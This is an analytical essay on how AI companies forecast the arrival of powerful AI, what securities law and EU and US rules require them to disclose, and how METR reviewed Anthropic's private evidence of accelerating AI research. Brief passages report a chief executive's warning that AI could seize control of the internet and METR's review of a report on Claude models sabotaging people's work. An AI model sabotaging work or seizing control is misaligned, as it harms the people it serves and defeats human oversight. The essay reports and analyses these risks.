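| March 2025 | Anthropic to the public | Powerful AI will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027 | Winning support for the same proposals |
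| October 2025 | OpenAI to the public | An AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028 are plausible | Explaining its research goals and spending |
| April 2026 | OpenAI to investors | Its computing capacity will reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 | Showing a lead over Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive to the public | AI could be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Arguing for a coordinated slowdown |
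| October 2026 | Anthropic to buyers of its shares | AI may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures | Meeting disclosure rules and selling shares |

### Anthropic's dates

In spring 2023 Anthropic wanted to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to AIwire (2023), which drew on documents TechCrunch had obtained. Anthropic wrote in its pitch deck that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

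Anthropic's prediction is more a deadline for investors than a forecast of what AI will do. Anyone who believed it had a reason to invest at once, because money invested after 2026 could not make a company one of the winners. The prediction is also ambiguous about who "anyone" is. If it meant new companies, the leaders could still be close together. If it included OpenAI and Google, Anthropic was predicting a single winner or a small closed group. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still overtaking each other.

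Anthropic gave officials a specific date two years later, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) told the office that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027".

These are different forecasts. Someone who gives powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 could honestly write the first sentence, but the second implies that arrival by then is more likely than not. The announcement credits the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The public announcement dropped that caution. Careless drafting could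 explain the omission as easily as marketing, but either way readers couldn't tell what Anthropic's median forecast was.

Anthropic's announcement defined powerful AI as AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Anthropic wanted the government to prepare "ambitious policy responses" and made recommendations on export controls and energy for data centres. When the administration published its plan, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. This overlap doesn't show that the forecast date persuaded anyone, since a government could want more data centres no matter when it expected powerful AI to arrive.

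In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months an AI might be able to direct a large group of agents and seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On October 26 the company filed its S-1, the registration document for a US share offering. Reuters had seen a draft in which Anthropic defined "Powerful AI" as able to "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Reuters' analysis, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, describes what such AI would do, including working for weeks with little human involvement, but reports no date for it.

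Anthropic's IPO filing gave investors information about the direction of AI progress. Anthropic told them that new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors would have learned more about timing from Amodei's public warning.

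### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI gave its best-known forecast dates in a livestream in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

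Reporters interpreted OpenAI's dates for automating AI research in at least three ways. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* called the dates goals. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the company as tracking towards them. The Information attributed a "very specific prediction" to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and reported that OpenAI expected to have the systems by then. Only an expectation implies that success is likely. A company might call a date plausible if it had a 30% chance of meeting it, and might set a goal with an even lower chance to motivate its staff.

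The milestone was also loosely defined. Harvey took "AI researcher" to mean AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously, but in a September 2026 post OpenAI described a system that would "work under human supervision". OpenAI also announced in the post that it had met its goal for the intern. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

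Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. It also found that most of the evidence was about spending. The criticism is fair, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's judgment was wrong. OpenAI could avoid this problem in 2028 by publishing a test for the automated researcher now and letting someone else run it.

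OpenAI gave investors a different kind of forecast in an April 2026 memo described by Quartz (2026). It put its computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecast 30 gigawatts by 2030, which requires growth of about 74% a year for five years. OpenAI also forecast that Anthropic would have seven to eight gigawatts by the end of 2027, and described its own growth as "materially ahead and widening". Computing capacity is easier to check than the arrival of an AI that can do research, and timeline forecasters can use it as an input.

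### What securities law requires in a stock offering

No US securities rule requires a company to tell investors when it expects AGI. A company selling shares to the public must describe the material risks of buying them, along with known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encourages projections that have a reasonable basis but does not require them. If executives were confident that their AI would automate the company's research within a year, they might have to disclose this as a known trend, though they could do so in general terms.

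The law also gives companies several reasons to leave dates out:

- **Before the public filing**, a company must not start selling its shares through publicity. The SEC has long advised companies at this stage to avoid issuing forecasts, especially of revenue and earnings. It is less clear how the advice applies to a warning about AI capabilities. When Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June 2026, it published a short notice with no price, no number of shares and nothing about future AI.
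- **In the registration document**, investors can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement even if it was an honest mistake.
- **The usual protection for forecasts is missing.** A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. It excludes statements made in an initial public offering.

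Securities law treats opinions somewhat more leniently than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a company writes in its prospectus, "We believe powerful AI will arrive in 2027." If the company believes this and powerful AI arrives in 2032, investors can't win a lawsuit just because the forecast was wrong. They might win if the executives privately expected 2032, or if the company left out internal results that seriously undermined the claim.

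Long lists of risks are weak evidence of what executives believe, because lawyers will include an unlikely disaster when leaving it out could be expensive. Anthropic's filing used 93 of its 335 pages for risk factors, and SpaceX's used 38 of more than 250. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Companies can tell private investors and banks much more than they publish. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck was subject to fraud laws, but the company did not have to publish it. During the 2026 offering, bankers complained about late financial projections, and Anthropic limited some banks to four people on the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). One person involved thought the company feared leaks.

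The rules changed for Anthropic when its shares began trading that November. It can use the 1995 protection for most later forecasts, but it must also follow Regulation FD, which restricts selective sharing with investors. If an executive deliberately tells one fund about a material internal forecast, the company has to publish it at the same time, unless the fund has agreed to keep it confidential. A company can still brief a regulator in private.

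### Whether short dates are marketing

Critics of AI companies say that executives name early dates to attract money, and the incentive certainly exists. Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion after taking in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors would pay more than 400 times that year's revenue only if they expected extraordinary growth. The 2023 pitch deck and the firmer wording in Anthropic's 2025 announcement are consistent with this criticism.

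Executives have also said things that could hurt sales of their companies' shares. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before Anthropic's offering, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its listing amid mounting safety risks, and the company held back a model that did badly in safety tests. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency laws to "more serious and binding regulation of AI". If he were using short timelines only to raise money, he would have had little reason to ask for rules that could delay his products.

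This reply has a weakness, because a warning that a product could endanger humanity is also a claim that the product is powerful. A company also commits itself to little by calling for a slowdown if it will slow down only when everyone else does. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking that position.

Companies' other forecasts offer better evidence of whether they exaggerate to investors. In August 2025 Anthropic told investors that it might bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, Fortune reported. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 at $35 billion. Since it earned less than $4.6 billion in all of 2025, more than $30 billion must have come in the first nine months of 2026, so the figure it gave investors was too low. Revenue isn't AI capability, but a company willing to say anything to impress investors would probably have exaggerated both.

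OpenAI's dates aren't extreme. Its target for a supervised AI researcher is March 2028, while Lifland and colleagues, who don't sell AI, think a more capable one is likely in 2027. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison of past forecasts.

AI companies probably believe the dates they give for advanced AI, but the certainty they express is partly marketing. Their beliefs may still be biased, because people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to found or join an AI company, and once there they mostly talk to colleagues who agree with them. Outsiders should give the most weight to the most carefully worded version of a company's forecast, and ask the company for a median and an 80% interval.

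### The European code that asks for dates

The European Union asks for something close to a timeline forecast. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must write a framework for managing severe risks. For each risk, they define measurable "tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.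 Every set of tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached, so companies should always have a higher tier to forecast.

In an invented example, a company reports in its framework that its best model has reached the first of three tiers for cyberattacks. It also includes its estimate that the chance of reaching the second tier is 10% by March 2027, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by the end of 2029, and it states its assumptions that its computing capacity will double every year and that nobody will order a slowdown.

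Companies must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of approving it or an update. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The publication rule doesn't specifically require the summary to include the dates.

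The estimate also differs from most public timeline forecasts. It concerns one company's models and a risk tier that the company defined itself, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts when any company will reach a common milestone. The two could be similar if a company defined a tier by the automation of AI research, which the Code lists as a possible source of risk. Dates from two companies with different tiers might still not be comparable.

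METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies that includes a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict the companies' decisions. The median score was about 18%. It scored only public versions, so the AI Office may have seen better ones.

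Whether the office can use the estimates depends partly on its staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody there was assigned to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies told the office from the outset that their plans might change, and the Code allows for this, so a missed date is not in itself a breach.

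### American laws that ask for safety information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require AI developers to forecast timelines. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could help officials forecast progress because they concern models the public hasn't seen.

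The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publicly dismissed a danger it privately expected within months could violate the law, even though it had no duty to publish a forecast.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a forecast either. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

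AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reuters described no commitment to provide timeline forecasts, though the government could still ask for them in the standards.

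| Rule | Main recipients | Timeline forecast required? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors and the public | No |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Yes, for the company's next risk tier, if it signed the safety chapter |
| California's SB 53 | Public and Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public and state regulators | No |
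| White House accord | Outside auditors and the federal government | None in the commitments reported so far |

An American official who wants a company's median forecast date therefore has to ask for it, and the company can refuse unless another legal power requires it to answer.

### Data that companies release by choice

Companies sometimes publish data that forecasters can use, even when they don't forecast a date themselves. OpenAI argued in its September post that the public needed to understand how the most capable systems were developing inside the companies, and that reporting risks and incidents was not enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, it released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

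To calculate loss, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each actual next piece of text, find its negative logarithm and average the results. Perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options. A loss of 0.41 gives a perplexity of about 1.5.

Loss normally falls more and more slowly. In a simple scaling law with an illustrative exponent, loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used for training. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the remaining loss by 11%, so each cut is smaller than the last. METR analysed OpenAI's record that same month, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through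 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

A forecaster can treat the lower loss as evidence that research sped up, and this evidence doesn't depend on what staff think of their tools. But there is no agreed way to convert lower loss into a date for an automated researcher. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can't rerun the test or compare the result with Anthropic's models. OpenAI also suggested that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. It didn't say how likely this was, just as Anthropic gave an early possibility without a likelihood in its submission to the White House.

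Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models, an input to timeline forecasts, had typically been too high. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities, but he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

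The correction matters for anyone who forecasts from computing power. If outsiders think a model used five times as much computing power as it did, they will underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of five. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the outsiders would miss about 11 months of algorithmic progress. They would also overestimate how much a chip shortage could delay the next model.

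California uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to define a frontier model. Going by Kaplan's figure, many of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Both companies chose what to release and when. Selective releases are more useful to outside forecasters than silence, but forecasters can't assume the unpublished data support the same conclusions. Releasing data on a regular schedule would help, as it does with forecasts.

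### What staff can disclose

Employees of AI companies see unpublished evidence that they often can't use in public. Even a forecast date alone can reveal something if readers know the forecaster has just seen an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he led the forecasts in *AI 2027*. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such terms. He could then criticise the company and publish his own dates, but a confidentiality agreement can still prevent a former employee from revealing the internal evidence behind a forecast.

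In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies held substantial non-public information about their systems and had only weak duties to share it with governments. They asked for a way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts while protecting trade secrets.

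Two years later, in July 2026, AI companies and employees called for ways to slow AI development, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* (2026). Staff can join a public call like this without breaking confidentiality. Their signatures show readers that people with inside knowledge are worried, but not whether those people expect superhuman AI in one year or ten.

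Sharing evidence with an evaluator can be riskier. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

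Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful with evaluators. An evaluator who gets a spreadsheet but can't freely ask the staff what it means may misjudge how fast research is moving.

The law protects some disclosures by employees. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from stopping anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation, which could include giving investors a forecast date that executives didn't believe. Neither gives an employee a general right to publish a timeline forecast based on confidential results.

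### How far the ExxonMobil comparison goes

People who suspect that AI companies know more than they admit can point to ExxonMobil. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the known projections by the company's scientists from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The scientists also correctly estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. In public, the company stressed how uncertain climate science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled people.

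ExxonMobil's case shows that a company can have good forecasts while telling the public something less alarming. The closest parallel is an understatement that METR found in the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR reported it within months, while historians took decades to report ExxonMobil's.

The comparison with ExxonMobil fails in other ways. ExxonMobil cast doubt on a danger that its own scientists expected, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have been predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon and warning of disaster. If they are misleading the public about timelines, they could be making them sound either shorter or longer than they believe. Climate scientists could also test ExxonMobil's projections against well-understood physics and independent research. There is no comparable theory of when AI will automate research, and a company's forecast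 of its own models is partly a plan that it can speed up or abandon.

Most importantly, Supran and colleagues had the internal documents. Nobody outside the AI companies has a similar collection of private forecasts to compare with what the companies told investors. The EU Code could create part of one, because signatories must date each version of their framework and log how and why they changed it. If a company gave the AI Office a median forecast of 2031 for a capability but told investors 2028, officials could notice the difference, though confidentiality rules would limit whom they could tell.

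## Independent reviews of evidence that companies keep private

An AI company can let an outsider examine evidence that the company won't publish and tell the public what that evidence supports. Readers then get a conclusion that doesn't come from the company, but they have to trust the reviewer, who may have seen only part of the evidence. The most detailed case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the increase came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. METR didn't forecast a date, but several forecasters changed theirs after reading the result.

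### What METR could see

METR's review of Anthropic ran for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, and METR used most of them to analyse data. Donors fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, though it would need the company's permission to do this kind of review again.

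METR's summary of the data, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- past improvements in training methods and in how efficiently Anthropic used its computers
- the computing power that went into training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
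- code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic redacted the full description of the data and refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. The interviews also excluded some topics from the start. METR worked from records and conversations. The consultant Markus Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

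METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on its work. A reviewer with 11 weeks could hardly have understood the data without such help, but METR therefore learned what many of the numbers meant from employees of the company it was reviewing.

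The unreleased models were the most valuable evidence METR saw. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

Anthropic's newer internal models made it more plausible that the change in its rate of progress was lasting. From the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's figure was also higher than Anthropic's own because it included the newer models. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times the earlier rate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a description of the model's abilities and risks), and adding the newer models raised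 the estimate to 1.9.

### What METR measured and what it judged

News stories mostly reported that Anthropic was progressing "twice as fast". METR gave three different figures, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Answer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster have Anthropic's benchmark scores grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement |
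| How much faster was Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks in October 2026 than between March 2024 and October 2025? | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | Judgement of most of the team |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | Guess, with substantial uncertainty |

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If Anthropic's models went from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19 (these numbers are invented), the ratio would be 1.9, meaning the company would be making almost two years of its earlier progress in one year.

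The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

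Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented example, if Anthropic had been gaining 13.5 points a year before October 2025 instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be an acceleration of only 1.4.

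METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. The team still disagreed after seeing that evidence, so the figure reflects the view of most people who worked on the project. Mowshowitz's summary labels the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it, so a forecaster who models it as an 80% or 95% interval is adding an assumption.

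The estimate of AI's share is even weaker. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training computing power faster than before. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

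To estimate how much AI has accelerated AI research, a forecaster needs to combine two judgements: how much the research has sped up, and how much of that increase AI caused. If research speed has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has raised the speed from 1 to 1.8. Applying 80% to the measured increase of 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the number in the AI Futures Project's November update. But if the true speed is 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, AI has raised the speed only to 1.15. If the true speed is 3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the result is 2.6. A timeline forecast would barely change with a
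 figure of 1.15 but would change enormously with 2.6.

### Why faster staff don't mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers than METR did. They voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. In October, they said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR discounted the polls because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's speed.

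Suppose staff spend four weeks of a ten-week research project working and six waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their work takes a third of a week, but the project still takes more than six weeks, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. The staff could use the time they save to start other projects, but those would need computers too, and some would fail.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is not evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason not to base a forecast on a poll.

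Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had raised a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier report that its staff found Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes making such a claim precise by asking whether the company would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post's author thought a yes very unlikely, but would have moved to much earlier timelines if that were the answer. Forecasters could use the answers to survey questions this specific.

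### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and Anthropic could speed up again as it automated more research tasks. AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR might have overestimated the acceleration because AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Ben Lorica (2026) considers it unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work, but he still thinks the central finding is significant. A company that wants to automate its researchers needs AI that can do both kinds of task, and an AI might run an experiment perfectly but be poor at deciding which one to run next. METR also worried that it had given too little weight to causes other than AI, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023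 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

Timeline forecasts depend most on whether the acceleration will continue. A milestone that is three years away at the old pace is 18 months away if the pace doubles, but two and a half years away if the doubled pace lasts only six months. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. However, its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

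Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so this is the part of the assessment that readers can check least. They can see the measured growth rate and some of the arguments about it, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the growth will last, and METR warns that it isn't sure.

### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, say whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing, and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they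 were meant to protect.

The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal". METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit everything together. Readers have to trust METR both to report the evidence accurately and to interpret it well. Another competent reviewer might have settled on 1.5 from the same documents. Readers can't tell how likely that is, and they can't check the hidden evidence against what they know from elsewhere.

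Redactions don't always have this effect. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that OpenAI's review of an earlier METR evaluation had removed material that included longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from the company. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. A reader who trusted METR that nothing important was missing could evaluate the rest of the argument directly.

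Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This may be true of AI's share of the acceleration or of the bottlenecks. The inference is less convincing for the overall speed, because METR's judgement of about 2 is barely higher than the 1.9 it measured and published. If the unpublished evidence had clearly shown much faster progress, METR could have given a higher figure, since Anthropic had no control over its conclusions.

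### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons and planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

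His second reason is the familiar argument about information hazards, which is stronger for methods than for quantities because a competitor can't copy a growth rate or a percentage. KSL reports that METR complained the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. But some quantities do reveal methods. A company that learned its rival's data had become five times as useful would know to look for improvements in its own data.

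Outsiders also can't tell McCandlish's two reasons apart. Anthropic would nearly always want to hide a detail that helps competitors for commercial reasons too, and the company was about to sell its shares to the public. It might have made the same cuts if it cared only about money. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

Brinsa's objection is different: secrecy can leave the public too little time to respond, even if Anthropic is right that the details are dangerous. If each model helps to build the next, the period between a private advance and its public disclosure is also when somebody could intervene. Giving the unredacted report to another reviewer or to a government would avoid much of this conflict, because either could check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report. He would have preferred fewer redactions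 but accepted them as a condition of the assessment, and he praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment at all.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own reports

The November assessment grew out of a practice that was about a year old. In October 2025, METR completed its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR was pleased with the process but warned that it wouldn't be robust if a developer tried to game it. In March, METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in the public version. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

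Two months later METR was much more critical. Anthropic's February risk report had a section on the danger that AI would automate AI research, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its model. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By the autumn, METR thought this speed-up was probably happening.

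The February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey, its internal tests of AI research skills and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers saw only summaries of this evidence. A report with no redactions can withhold as much as a heavily redacted one, because its author can summarise the evidence instead of redacting it.

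On August 14, Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

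METR had also seen the private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

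The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. That guess would have been too low, and the reader would not have known that the company thought 2 was plausible. Anthropic could have prevented this by publishing its central estimate with a range. It is hard to see how "about 1.9, possibly above 2" could have helped a competitor.

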